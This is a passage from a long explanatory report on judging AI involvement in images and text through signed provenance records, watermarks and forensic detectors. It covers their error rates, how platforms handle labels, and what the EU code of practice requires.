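| Program manifest: region of 300 by 200 pixels | Where AI made the change | What the area held before |
| Program manifest: all actions included | The program states that it listed every action | Whether it did |
| Hash matches the file | Nobody has changed the picture since the program exported it | Nothing about the picture before that |

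The label in the proposed scheme was a range, "AI-corrected or AI-altered", because of the fourth entry. The editor may be able to narrow it. A camera's manifest can contain a thumbnail of the original, in which a person standing in the edited area would probably be visible but a speck of dust would not. If the thumbnail is too small, the editor can ask the contributor for the original file and check it against the camera's manifest. A match would prove that the file is the picture the camera signed, and the editor could then compare it with the edited version.

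How certain the label can be depends on whether the record states that it lists all actions. In the earlier edition of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, software may assume that the list is incomplete if this statement is missing. The record then wouldn't cover the work from the first version to the last, and the certainty grade should drop from "established" to "supported".

The newspaper will probably change the picture too. In an example from the same edition, a newspaper's media desk crops a photograph and darkens its edges, and its software adds a manifest listing those two edits. The AI edit would still be visible in the previous manifest, as long as the newspaper's website keeps the record when it publishes the picture.

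### From record to grade

A good record can support most of the contribution grades, but each has a weak point:

| Contribution grade | Entries that support it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| No AI content | A capture or human creation, only non-generative edits, and a complete list of actions | Relies on the program to recognise its own generative tools |
| AI-corrected | Existing work, then "enhanced" with a generative code | The program decides what counts as an enhancement |
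| AI-altered | Human work, then "edited" or "placed" with a generative code | "Edited" may also cover the removal of dust |
| Jointly made | A blank file into which someone placed human and AI elements | The order of the work may be missing |
| AI-made | "Created" with trainedAlgorithmicMedia, and no later content from a person | humanEdits doesn't separate corrections from new content |

The action names help more than the source types. C2PA uses "enhanced" only for changes that don't alter the content's meaning, such as noise reduction, and "edited" for editorial changes. This is close to the scheme's division between corrections and content changes.

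Order matters because the scheme's labels depend on whether people had a complete version before AI first changed the content. A chain of manifests shows which saved version came first. But within a single manifest, C2PA does not specify the order of actions after the first, and the time of each action is optional. If someone pastes in AI elements and paints around them in one session, the record may not show which they did first.

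C2PA records have no field for a certainty grade. The closest field is a *review rating*, which scores an assertion from 1 to 5 and can include a reason, such as the use of another company's filter whose effect the program doesn't know. Software that reads the record may ignore the rating. C2PA defines 1 as worst and 5 as best but gives the numbers between them no fixed meaning, so a 3 can't stand for "probably". This follows from C2PA's principle that its specifications should not include judgments about whether provenance data is good or bad. A publisher can put its own certainty grade in a custom assertion, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret it unless the companies agree on the format.

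The standard is better at recording that information is missing than at recording uncertainty. A program can record an "unknown" action if something happened that it can't specify. If a validator finds an ingredient without a manifest, it reports unknown provenance and doesn't reject the file. IPTC's broad code "composite" covers a mix of elements that may or may not include generative AI. A labeller can translate all of these into a range of grades or into "unknown".

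C2PA goes too far when it argues, in its 2025 explanation, that people can still trust a file based on its latest signer even if the file's history is incomplete. That may be reasonable for checking whether a newspaper stands behind a picture, but it doesn't help someone find out what happened to the picture before the newspaper received it.

### Who writes, keeps and displays the records

C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) counts more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates. The first consumer camera to write the records was Leica's M11-P in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Dream machine* (2026) adds professional models from Sony, Nikon and Canon, along with Photoshop, Premiere and Lightroom, and lists partial support in the video editors DaVinci Resolve, Final Cut Pro and Avid Media Composer. These lists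 don't show how many pictures in circulation have a record. The products listed are mostly professional equipment, so an ordinary snapshot without a record is no cause for suspicion.

AI Productivity reports that OpenAI was already attaching records to DALL-E images in 2024, and that it announced wider support and a public checking tool in May 2026. How a user saves a file can affect whether the record survives. A reporter for The Decoder found that videos from OpenAI's Sora generator kept their records when he used the download button but lost them when he right-clicked and chose "Save as". Another user's tests, described in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, found records only in Sora videos downloaded without the visible watermark, although OpenAI had said that all Sora videos had records. Both were small tests by individuals, and OpenAI may have changed the software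 since.

The largest losses occur on social media. Platforms routinely resize and compress what people upload, which breaks the hard binding even if the picture looks the same, and many also remove metadata. TikTok promised in May 2024 to label uploads automatically if they carried Content Credentials from other companies' tools, as Fortune (2024) reported. Later tests found that TikTok and its competitors missed most AI content:

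- In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, put 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them correctly, or 33 percent.
- The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that it was AI-made, in a description that viewers had to open.
- In March 2026 Indicator repeated its audit with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

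These tests checked labels rather than the underlying records. A platform that shows no label may have deleted the record, kept it without displaying it, or received a file that never had one. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* suggests that incompatible formats cause some of the failures. In the March audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, which write C2PA records. Meta AI writes the IPTC code into ordinary metadata. Instagram recognised some of those images, but the other platforms did not.

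IPTC recommends ordinary metadata as a place for the code and treats a C2PA manifest as an alternative, so Meta AI's practice is legitimate. But this means the same code can appear with or without a signature, and anyone can edit the unsigned version with common software. A label should therefore give "signed record" as its evidence basis only if a validator has checked one.

Websites can also put the source codes in the hidden markup of their pages, where search engines can read them. Very few do. The codes appeared on fewer than 1,000 domains in Google's index for July 2026, as cited in *IPTCDigitalSourceEnumeration*.

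Because so many records are lost, a missing one is almost no evidence of whether AI was involved. A labeller can sometimes use a watermark to find a stored copy of the record. Otherwise, the best chance is to ask the maker for the original file from the camera or program, because screenshots and copies from social media usually lack the record.

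## What a watermark can and cannot show

A watermark is part of the words, pixels or sound, so unlike a signed record it can survive copying and screenshots. But it carries much less information, and often shows only that a particular provider's system was involved.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. 200 tokens make roughly 150 English words. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and a random number determines which one it writes. After "The weather today was cold and", "overcast" and "grey" are both likely, and readers rarely care which.

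Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains how a watermark uses such choices. The model replaces the ordinary random number with one it calculates from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can repeat the calculation for each word and check whether the choices match the key more often than they would by chance.

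Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a simple version, the "green list", in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). At each step the key and the preceding words select a random part of the vocabulary as green, and the model makes green words somewhat more probable. Someone who writes without the key uses green words only as often as chance predicts. The detector counts the green words and calculates a score, which *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as

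z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words (strictly, tokens), g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of green words expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus of green words, and the denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance.

Suppose that half the vocabulary is green at each step, so γ is 0.5, and that the watermark raises the green share of the AI's words to 60 percent. In 200 words, 100 green words are expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. The AI's text has about 120, so z is 20 / 7.07, or 2.83. In 1,000 words, the AI's text has about 600 green words, compared with 500 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 15.8, so z is 6.32.

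Now suppose a person replaces half the text, a whole paragraph at a time. The new words are green half the time, so the green share falls to 55 percent and z halves:

| Text | Average number of green words | z | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, all from the AI | 120 | 2.83 | 69% |
| 200 words, half replaced | 110 | 1.41 | 18% |
| 1,000 words, all from the AI | 600 | 6.32 | Over 99% |
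| 1,000 words, half replaced | 550 | 3.16 | 81% |

The last column assumes that the detector reports a hit when z is above 2.33, which happens by chance in about 1 percent of unmarked texts. The long text with half its words replaced is easier to detect than the unedited short text.

Scattered edits damage a watermark more than replaced paragraphs do. Each green list depends on the preceding words, so changing one word also makes the test unreliable for the next few. If the list depends on the three preceding words, replacing a random quarter of the words leaves only about 32 percent of positions usable as evidence.

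The formula also slightly underestimates how often the z-score produces false positives in practice, as *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) therefore also develops tests based on the score's true distribution. A provider should measure its false positive rate on human writing rather than calculate it from the z-score.

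### Where the signal is weak

A provider can make the mark stronger by favouring green words more heavily. In the original green-list paper, text generated with a method called beam search reached an average z above 5 in only 35 tokens. But favouring green words more heavily also interferes more with the model's word choices, so providers have looked for marks that leave those choices unchanged on average.

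The journalist 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, gives the example of a model that is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent, and the other half lower it to 30 percent. The two words remain equally likely on average across all keys, but someone who holds the actual key can detect the bias. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When Google tested SynthID-Text on some of its Gemini chatbot traffic, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

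No watermarking method can mark a word that the model had no real choice about. For example, only "Mathematica" is correct after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Mathematics, code and strictly factual passages therefore carry a weaker watermark than an essay. Text that an AI only proofread carries a very weak one, because the AI chose only the corrections.

### Images and sound

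A picture has much more room for a watermark than a paragraph does, because millions of its pixel values can change slightly without anyone noticing. The generator can embed the watermark as it makes the picture, or a separate program can add it afterwards. A trained decoder then looks for it. In a 2023 design called Stable Signature, the generator hides the same string of bits in every picture. According to *Watermarking*, an anonymous online course page, the decoder still recognised more than 90 percent of pictures cropped to a tenth of their content, with a false positive rate below one in a million.

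An audio watermark is a faint pattern spread through the sound. A decoder can detect the pattern, but listeners don't hear it. A video can carry watermarks in both its frames and its soundtrack.

### What a hit means

A hit means a particular provider's system probably produced or processed some of the content. Anthropic states that its text watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every word, so a hit on a translated novel doesn't mean AI invented the story. An article by a person might also produce a hit if it quotes a long answer from a chatbot.

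The marks that Anthropic and OpenAI put in text don't identify the user. They also don't show whether the content is true, since both people and AI can write accurate or false reports.

In the invented newspaper case, if the AI that "polished" the article had only corrected commas, it would have chosen too few words for a detector to find a watermark. A detected watermark would therefore be evidence against the grade "AI-corrected", but the article could still be "AI-altered", "jointly made" or "AI-made". The editor would need the drafts to choose among these grades.

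The weight a hit deserves depends on the detector's threshold. OpenAI reports its results at a target false positive rate of 1 percent, ten times the rate that Russell and colleagues measured for Pangram, a forensic detector that needs no watermark. A watermark is therefore not automatically stronger evidence than forensic detection. In the green-list example, z-scores of 2.4 and 6.3 both count as hits, but a score of at least 2.4 occurs by chance in nearly one in a hundred unmarked texts, and a score of at least 6.3 in fewer than one in a billion. An editor who receives only a yes or no should ask the provider for the score, or at least the threshold.

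People can also deliberately remove marks from AI content or forge them on human work.

### Which generators mark their output

A detector can find only watermarks for which it has the key. If Anthropic's detector finds nothing, the text may still come from a Gemini model or from a model that doesn't watermark its output. Apparently no one has independently counted how many generators watermark their output, so the best guide is what providers and reporters have said about individual products.

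Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text carries the watermark worldwide. For six older ones, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model samples words. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes OpenAI's later and more cautious plan, dated 5 October 2026, to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex within weeks, but only for eligible users in the EU. Business customers using OpenAI's API can turn the mark on in any country.

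The personal newsletter mvidmar says Google uses SynthID to mark text, images, audio and video. Mistral, a French AI company, presented a text watermark in *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December 2026.

| Provider | Text | Images and sound |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Watermark on supported models, worldwide | Signed records on supported image files |
| OpenAI | Watermark for eligible EU users, optional for customers of its programming interface | Watermarks and signed records |
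| Google | Watermark on Gemini's text | Watermarks on images, audio and video |

For image files, Anthropic describes only a signed record, which doesn't alter the picture, so a screenshot of a chart Claude made would have neither a record nor a watermark.

What a search for watermarks can show depends as much on when the content was made as on which product made it. Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) noted that OpenAI was then marking mainly images and audio. The author and magazine behind "The Blue Fighter" traced the story to the spring of 2025, so the Caine Prize trustees could have learned very little from a search for watermarks.

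### How much survives ordinary handling

Even if a provider marked a text, the detector may miss the mark. OpenAI tested its text watermark, textGrain, at a false positive target of 1 percent. Rijo reports that for psychology texts, the detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages and about 95 percent of 400-token passages. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics texts.

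Editing quickly weakens a watermark. In 400-token texts, the detection rate was 92 percent before editing, 66 percent after synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, and 17 percent after they replaced a quarter. A careful writer revising an AI draft could easily change that much without trying to hide the AI's part. Detection is therefore likely to fail most often on work that mixes human and AI writing, which most needs a graded label.

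Mistral reports detection rates of 91 to 95 percent at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. That is a stricter test than OpenAI's, but the two results are comparable only if the passages were equally long and on similar subjects.

Translation can erase a mark too. If Claude writes an article and another company's program translates it, Claude's mark will probably disappear.

Image watermarks survive everyday handling better than signed records do. OpenAI uses both on its images because the watermark can remain detectable after the record is gone. But little public data exists on how often commercial image and audio watermarks survive compression or re-recording. The result for Stable Signature comes from one research design, so it can't be generalized to SynthID or any other product.

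The absence of a detectable watermark is good evidence that a text has no AI content only in narrow cases, such as when a school knows that the only AI system a pupil could have used adds watermarks, the text is long, and nobody has edited it. In most other cases, a label should record "no watermark found" as the result of a check, without grading the work "no AI content" on that basis.

### Estimating the marked share of a text

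A labeller who detects a watermark will usually want to know how much of the text the AI wrote, but the green-list count doesn't show this. Suppose a 1,000-word article has 550 green words. The AI may have written half of it with a green share of 60 percent, or all of it with a green share of 55 percent. The count can't distinguish these cases because the green share of AI text varies with the subject, and the detector has no record of how many choices the model had at each word.

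Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* that this ambiguity is inherent in green-list marks. They also showed that some other marks allow an estimate of the watermarked proportion. One is Gumbel-max, which Mistral's watermark also uses. Its key gives every candidate word a secret number between 0 and 1, and the model favours words with high numbers. If two words are equally likely, the model picks the one with the higher number, so the numbers of the words it picks average two-thirds, while those of words chosen by a person average one-half.

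The estimate comes from the lowest numbers, which marked words rarely have. In unmarked text, about 10 percent of the numbers should be below 0.1. A 1,200-word article has about 1,600 tokens, so if it were unmarked, about 160 tokens should have numbers below 0.1. If only 96 do, the simplest estimate is that 1 − 96/160, or 40 percent, of the tokens carry the mark. Chance typically moves that count by about 10, which shifts the estimate by 6 percentage points. In a 200-token passage, the same method would typically be off by about 17 points.

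Li and colleagues refined this method by using all the numbers and comparing them with marked text from a similar model. They tested it on text from three open models, mixing marked and unmarked tokens in known proportions. The figures below are for the Gumbel-max mark. Raising a model's *temperature* setting makes its word choices more varied.

| Test | Average error of the best general estimator |
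|---|---|
| News text, temperature 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points |
| Scientific text, temperature 1 | 1.1 to 1.7 points |
| News text, temperature 0.7 | 2.6 to 7.5 points |

An older method, which labels each token separately and then adds up the labels, was off by 8 to 28 points in the same tests. The newer method's errors are small, but they seem to have been measured on hundreds of documents pooled together. Errors shrink roughly with the square root of the amount of text, so an estimate for one article would be much less accurate.

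Even a perfect estimate would measure how much of the watermark survives, not how much of the text the AI wrote. If a person changes every fourth word of an AI draft, the draft loses far more than a quarter of its watermark. The method also assumes that edits are spread fairly evenly, and it does not account for which words matter.

Xiang Li, first author on both this study and OpenAI's textGrain paper, told 樊 that the watermark gives a clue to a text's origin but can't directly show how much of the text came from AI and how much from people. A public label shouldn't give a percentage based on this evidence.

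### Finding the marked passages

Locating the AI's words is harder still. Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, found that a detector can sometimes establish that a text contains marked words even when it cannot reliably identify any of them. They also proved that no method of the kind they studied, which judges each word by its own score, can sort all the words correctly, however long the text. A threshold low enough to catch weakly marked words also catches too many unmarked ones.

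The researchers then tested a new method, SPOT, on 1,000 news texts that a small open model had continued for 400 tokens each. A program replaced 10 to 40 percent of the tokens at random. Each method could wrongly select at most about 5 percent of the unmarked positions. At temperature 1, SPOT found 43 percent of the surviving marked positions, compared with 20 percent for the better of two earlier methods. SPOT found 20 percent at temperature 0.7 and 12 percent at 0.5.

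Suppose 200 of a text's 400 tokens still carry a mark. At temperature 1, SPOT would correctly highlight about 86 of them and wrongly highlight about 10 others. If only 20 tokens carried a mark, it would highlight about 9 correctly and 19 wrongly, so most of the highlighted tokens would be unmarked.

A newspaper rarely needs to trace single words, and testing whole paragraphs gives each test more evidence. But each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. An editor who divides a 1,200-word article with no watermark into six passages and tests each at a 1 percent false positive rate has about a 6 percent chance of at least one false positive. The editor should use a positive result to decide where to compare drafts, and should label a passage as AI's work only if the drafts support that result.

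### What the EU code requires of marks and detectors

About 190 companies and organisations had signed the voluntary EU code of practice by August 2026, according to Anthropic. Bontcheva and colleagues require both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs, because no single technique is reliable enough. Some closed products are exempt, such as teaching devices whose output can't leave them.

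Text that someone can copy and paste has nowhere to keep metadata, so the code requires only a watermark on such *free-form* text, and only above 200 tokens. It accepts that the mark may be less reliable there than in very long text. At 200 tokens, OpenAI's detector missed about one in five unedited psychology passages. A study for the European Commission (2026) judged existing text-marking techniques promising against five criteria, including how well a mark withstands editing and how hard it is to forge.

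The code also lists the everyday handling that marks should survive as far as technology allows. For pictures and sound, this includes compression, cropping, screenshots, and re-recording audio as it plays aloud. For text, it includes replacing words with synonyms, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. But the code sets no minimum detection rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test their marks against their own benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare companies' claims.

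Providers must offer a free detector, although small providers may charge heavy users. If the public may see the content, the public must normally have access to the detector too. For free-form text, however, providers may restrict the detector to verified experts, such as journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups, because its results could mislead people. This restriction must end once better detectors are established.

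Both Anthropic and OpenAI currently limit their text detectors in this way. The restriction is sensible while so many edited texts lose their watermarks, since a pupil or author could otherwise be accused because of a hit alone. But it may also prevent a writer who wants to challenge a hit from repeating the test.

The opinion editor in the invented case could apply for access as a member of the media, but would have to query each company separately. The code tries to fix this by requiring signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a common way to query each other's detectors, put a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, run a shared detector, or choose another solution that works comparably well. None of these would find marks from companies that don't take part.

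Where technically feasible, a detection result must show whether it rests on metadata, a watermark, forensic detection or something else. These categories nearly match those for the evidence basis in the proposed scheme, so an editor can copy the one given in the result onto the label. The result may also show what proportion of the content AI generated or changed, and where. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest keeping such detail from general users if it could confuse them. Given the detection errors found in studies of mixed text, providers that show this detail for text should add a margin of error.

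Users can also ask for a digitally signed copy of the result, with a hash of the tested content, the name of the detector and the time of the test. An editor should keep this copy with the drafts. If the author later disputes the label, the editor can use the hash to check whether the detector tested the published version or an earlier one.

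## Estimating AI involvement from the content itself

A forensic detector examines only the content, so an editor can run it on any text or picture, including copies without metadata and output from AI systems that don't mark their work. It performs much better on work that is wholly human or wholly AI-made than on a mixture.

### How a detector works and what its score means

Most current text detectors are language models that a developer has retrained to distinguish human writing from AI writing. The developer needs examples whose origin is certain, so the human ones usually date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI models write the matching examples on the same subjects. Training adjusts the detector until human examples score near 0 and AI examples near 1. The developer then picks a threshold above which the detector labels a text as AI-written. Some older detectors skip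 this training and measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since AI tends to choose predictable words.

As with the classifiers for old masters, a score of 0.9 measures resemblance to one group of examples and doesn't mean a 90 percent chance that AI was involved. That chance also depends on how common AI involvement is in the kind of content being tested.

The same score, such as 0.5, can also mean different things on different detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on 104,752 documents that non-native writers had sent to an English editing service between 2018 and 2022. They converted every result to a scale from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.5 or higher as AI. Binoculars flagged almost none of the documents, while Log-rank flagged almost all of them. Log-rank might do reasonably well with a better threshold,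 so the result is weak evidence of its quality.

Park and colleagues also tested the same documents after the service's human editors had polished them. One detector's false positive rate fell from 16.7 to 7.6 percent, while another's rose from 25.2 to 31.6 percent. People wrote both versions, so the detectors were reacting to style. One of the researchers works for the editing service, and the study didn't include commercial detectors.

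*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that an AI detector, unlike a plagiarism checker, cannot show a copied passage as evidence. An accused author therefore has nothing specific to rebut.

### Grading how much AI edited a text

The detector Pangram nearly always gives a score close to 0 or 1 to human texts that AI has polished to different degrees, so its score can't be used to measure how much polishing was done. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that estimates the amount of editing instead. Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells Pangram.

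The EditLens team gave AI models human-written reviews, stories, news and educational articles, with 303 editing instructions that ranged from fixing grammar to "Make this an A paper". They calculated the distance in meaning and style between each original and its edited version, then trained EditLens to predict that distance from the edited version alone. They treated texts with very small distances as human-written and those with large distances as fully AI-generated. Three experienced readers also judged which of two edits had changed a text more. The readers' judgments agreed moderately well with each other and with the calculated distance.

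The table shows how well three detectors sorted the test texts. The grade columns give F1 scores, which combine the share of a grade's texts that the detector identified with the share of the texts it assigned to that grade that belonged there. A perfect score is 100.

| Detector | Overall accuracy | Human | AI-edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 90.2% | 90.4 | 86.8 | 94.1 |
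| GPTZero, a commercial rival | 74.7% | 77.3 | 50.9 | 89.8 |
| Pangram | 73.0% | 76.4 | 43.2 | 89.0 |

All three did worst on edited text. EditLens also had an advantage because its training and test texts came from the same collection. Its average F1 score fell from 90.4 to 86.6 on emails and to 85.0 on one AI model's output, neither of which was in its training data.

An independent test gave a less favourable result. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, had three AI models edit about a thousand human texts in many different ways, which produced 273,420 edited versions. They then ran a smaller, public version of EditLens on them. The right answer was always "AI-edited". The table gives rounded figures:

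| Share of the text that AI changed | Right: "AI-edited" | Wrong: "human" | Wrong: "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 42% | 58% | Under 1% |
| 20–40% | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| 40–60% | 78% | 5% | 18% |
| 60–80% | 60% | 1% | 39% |
| Over 80% | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| All texts | 68% | 5% | 27% |

The most common confusion was between heavy editing and full generation. EditLens also classified 41.7 percent of grammar-corrected texts as untouched human writing, which matters little if the label treats corrections as harmless. Results varied widely with the AI model that did the editing. EditLens classified 40.4 percent of the texts edited by a Llama model as AI-generated, but only 11.5 percent of those edited by OpenAI's GPT-OSS. A labeller seldom knows which program a writer used. Shan and colleagues also tuned the thresholds to texts of this kind, so anyone using fixed thresholds may get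 worse results.

Part of the confusion is deliberate. Thai and colleagues count a text as AI-generated once AI has rewritten it thoroughly enough, even if a person wrote the original, and GPTZero defines its "AI" label similarly. The scheme proposed earlier would grade such a text "AI-altered", so a detector's "AI-generated" label can't establish that a text is "AI-made".

An EditLens score near the middle is ambiguous because it could come from a human draft that AI rewrote ("AI-altered") or from an AI draft that a person rewrote ("jointly made"). On average, one round of AI editing raised the scores of human texts by 0.38, and expert human editing lowered the scores of AI drafts by 0.33.

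### Human text with a light polish

Detectors that most people use as a yes-or-no test often flag text that AI has only lightly polished. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had AI lightly edit abstracts of research papers. Among abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64 percent of the edited versions, and GPTZero flagged 38 percent of the edited versions. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80 percent of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 49 percent.

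The paper treats these flags as a false-positive risk, but whether they are errors depends on what a flag is taken to mean. A flag on an AI-edited abstract is correct if it means only that AI was involved, but not if it means that AI wrote the abstract. An author whose journal allows language editing could therefore follow the rules and still face an accusation. Programs called humanizers, which rewrite AI text to avoid detection, reduced the detection of fully synthetic text to almost nothing, so a simple threshold can put honest authors at greater risk than dishonest ones who use these programs.

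### Finding the passages that AI wrote or changed

If a person writes one paragraph and AI writes the next, the text has a boundary, and several research groups try to find it by classifying sentences or segments. Pangram also scores a long text in segments before giving an overall result. But if AI paraphrases a person's paragraph, the ideas and the words come from different sources throughout. Thai and colleagues argue that asking which sentences are human then makes no sense, so they score the text as a whole.

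*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI changed each word and, if so, how much. Averaging these estimates over a text gives the *scope* of the editing (the share of words affected) and its *intensity* (how far the affected words moved from the original). Multiplying the two gives the overall amount. This amount is 0.12 if AI lightly smooths 60 percent of an article at an intensity of 0.2, and also if it adds wholly new sentences that make up 12 percent of the article, at an intensity of 1. A single score would therefore hide whether AI smoothed the style or added new content, such as an accusation.

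MixDetect was trained on pairs of original and edited texts but needs only the edited text when used. For an edited and an unedited word drawn at random from the test texts, it ranked the edited word higher 88.5 percent of the time. Many of these word pairs come from different texts, however, while an editor has only one text to check. Average precision, which reflects how many of the highest-scoring words AI had changed, was 0.84 when all the texts were pooled and 0.68 within single texts. The intensity estimates for individual words correlated only weakly with the measured values (0.38).

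Words that AI deleted get no score because they are no longer in the text. If AI cuts "allegedly" from a sentence about a crime, a map of edited words may not show the change.

### One artist and one robot

Chen and Alves-Oliveira (2026), in *Patch-Based Spatial Authorship Attribution in Human–Robot Collaborative Paintings*, tried to identify which parts of a painting were made by a person and which by a robot. An artist painted seven abstract pictures and a robot arm painted eight, using the same type of canvas, acrylic paint and brush. The researchers scanned the paintings and divided the scans into 136,977 overlapping squares, each about 6 millimetres wide. A neural network learned to classify each square as human, robot or blank canvas. In each round, it trained on 14 paintings and classified the squares of the fifteenth.

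The network classified 88.8 percent of the squares correctly on average, with a range of 69.0 to 99.4 percent across paintings. A majority vote of each painting's squares identified the maker of 13 of the 15 paintings. These results slightly overstate the network's accuracy, because in each round the researchers kept the version that did best on the painting they were testing.

The artist and the robot then painted five pictures together. Nobody could say for every square who had painted it, so the researchers couldn't calculate the network's accuracy. They marked 1,640 squares in which they could see the work of both, and measured the network's uncertainty on a scale from 0 (certainly one maker) to 1 (both equally likely). The typical uncertainty was 64 percent higher than in the paintings by a single maker.

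Despite that increase, uncertainty in the mixed squares was typically low, with a median of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the artist's own paintings and 0.13 for the robot's. At 0.18, the network still gave one maker a probability of about 97 percent. A third of the mixed squares scored above 0.5, but so did about a sixth of the others. High uncertainty can suggest which squares to examine more closely, but it can't prove that a square is mixed.

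The trained network is valid only for this artist and this robot because it learned only how their brushstrokes differ. Another artist's very regular strokes might resemble the robot's, and new control software could change the robot's strokes. An artist who wants to document shared work with a different machine would have to train a new network on paintings that each had made alone. This is feasible for a living artist with a robot in the studio, but it is hardly feasible for an outsider with a single canvas.

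General-purpose chatbots can't replace such a network. In *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) showed six AI models nearly 40,000 real paintings, along with AI imitations, and asked whether each was a real work by a named painter. GPT-4.1-mini rejected over 95 percent of the imitations from one image generator, but it also tended to reject genuine paintings. None of the six models accepted the *Mona Lisa* as a Leonardo. Those models are now out of date, but tests of newer ones should also include genuine works, because a model that rejects every painting would also reject every fake.

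### How often detectors flag human writing

The most useful independent figures come from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays by applicants to an American master's programme. Each applicant had submitted at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. The essays from 2020 to 2022 should contain practically no AI writing, so any flag on them is almost certainly wrong. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its program.

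| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged, by year | Applicants with at least one wrong flag, by year |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The "AI" labels are very reliable in this test, but the "mixed" label, which a graded scheme needs most, is much less so. Treating "mixed" as a flag would have wrongly flagged nearly one applicant in eight in Pangram's worst year.

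Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This is good evidence that detectors have improved since the 2023 Stanford study of non-native writing. However, applicants to a selective master's programme probably write better English than most learners, so the result may not hold for beginners. The evidence that detectors falsely flag autistic writers seems to be only anecdotal, and nobody can yet estimate how often it happens.

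Text length also affects how reliable a detector is. Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, reported that its false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Most other detectors also have a recommended minimum. A result for a caption or a short social media post therefore deserves little weight, and an editor who tests an article one paragraph at a time can easily submit less text than the minimum.

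New AI models mainly make detectors miss more AI text. Using 14 simple features of style, Shan and colleagues could tell AI from human writing with 91.7 percent accuracy, but only 78.6 percent when the AI was GPT-5.4-mini. Commercial detectors seem to keep up better. In a small check for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged all the output of newer models and none of the 200 human texts. That result is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.5 percent.

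A new AI model doesn't change human writing, so it affects a detector's false positive rate only if the detector's maker retrains it or lowers its threshold to catch more AI text. An error rate therefore applies to only one version of a detector. Isley and colleagues tested version 3.1 of Pangram, while Russell and colleagues used version 2 when they measured an error rate of 0.10 percent on newspaper opinion pieces.

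The false positive rate for human writing today is harder to measure, because researchers can no longer assume that a recent text is free of AI. The two detectors flagged 9 to 15 percent of the recent, unaltered abstracts in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, and no one knows how many of those flags were wrong. Comparing detectors gives a rough check. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had classed as AI and half as human. GPTZero and Pangram disagreed on 118 articles, even with GPTZero's "mixed" results counted as AI. Pangram classed 108 of these as AI and GPTZero classed them as human.

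Experienced readers do worse than the software. Five admissions officers judged up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. When an officer thought an essay was more likely written by AI, GPTZero's classification matched 67.8 percent of the time.

### The EU code's judgement and the makers' reply

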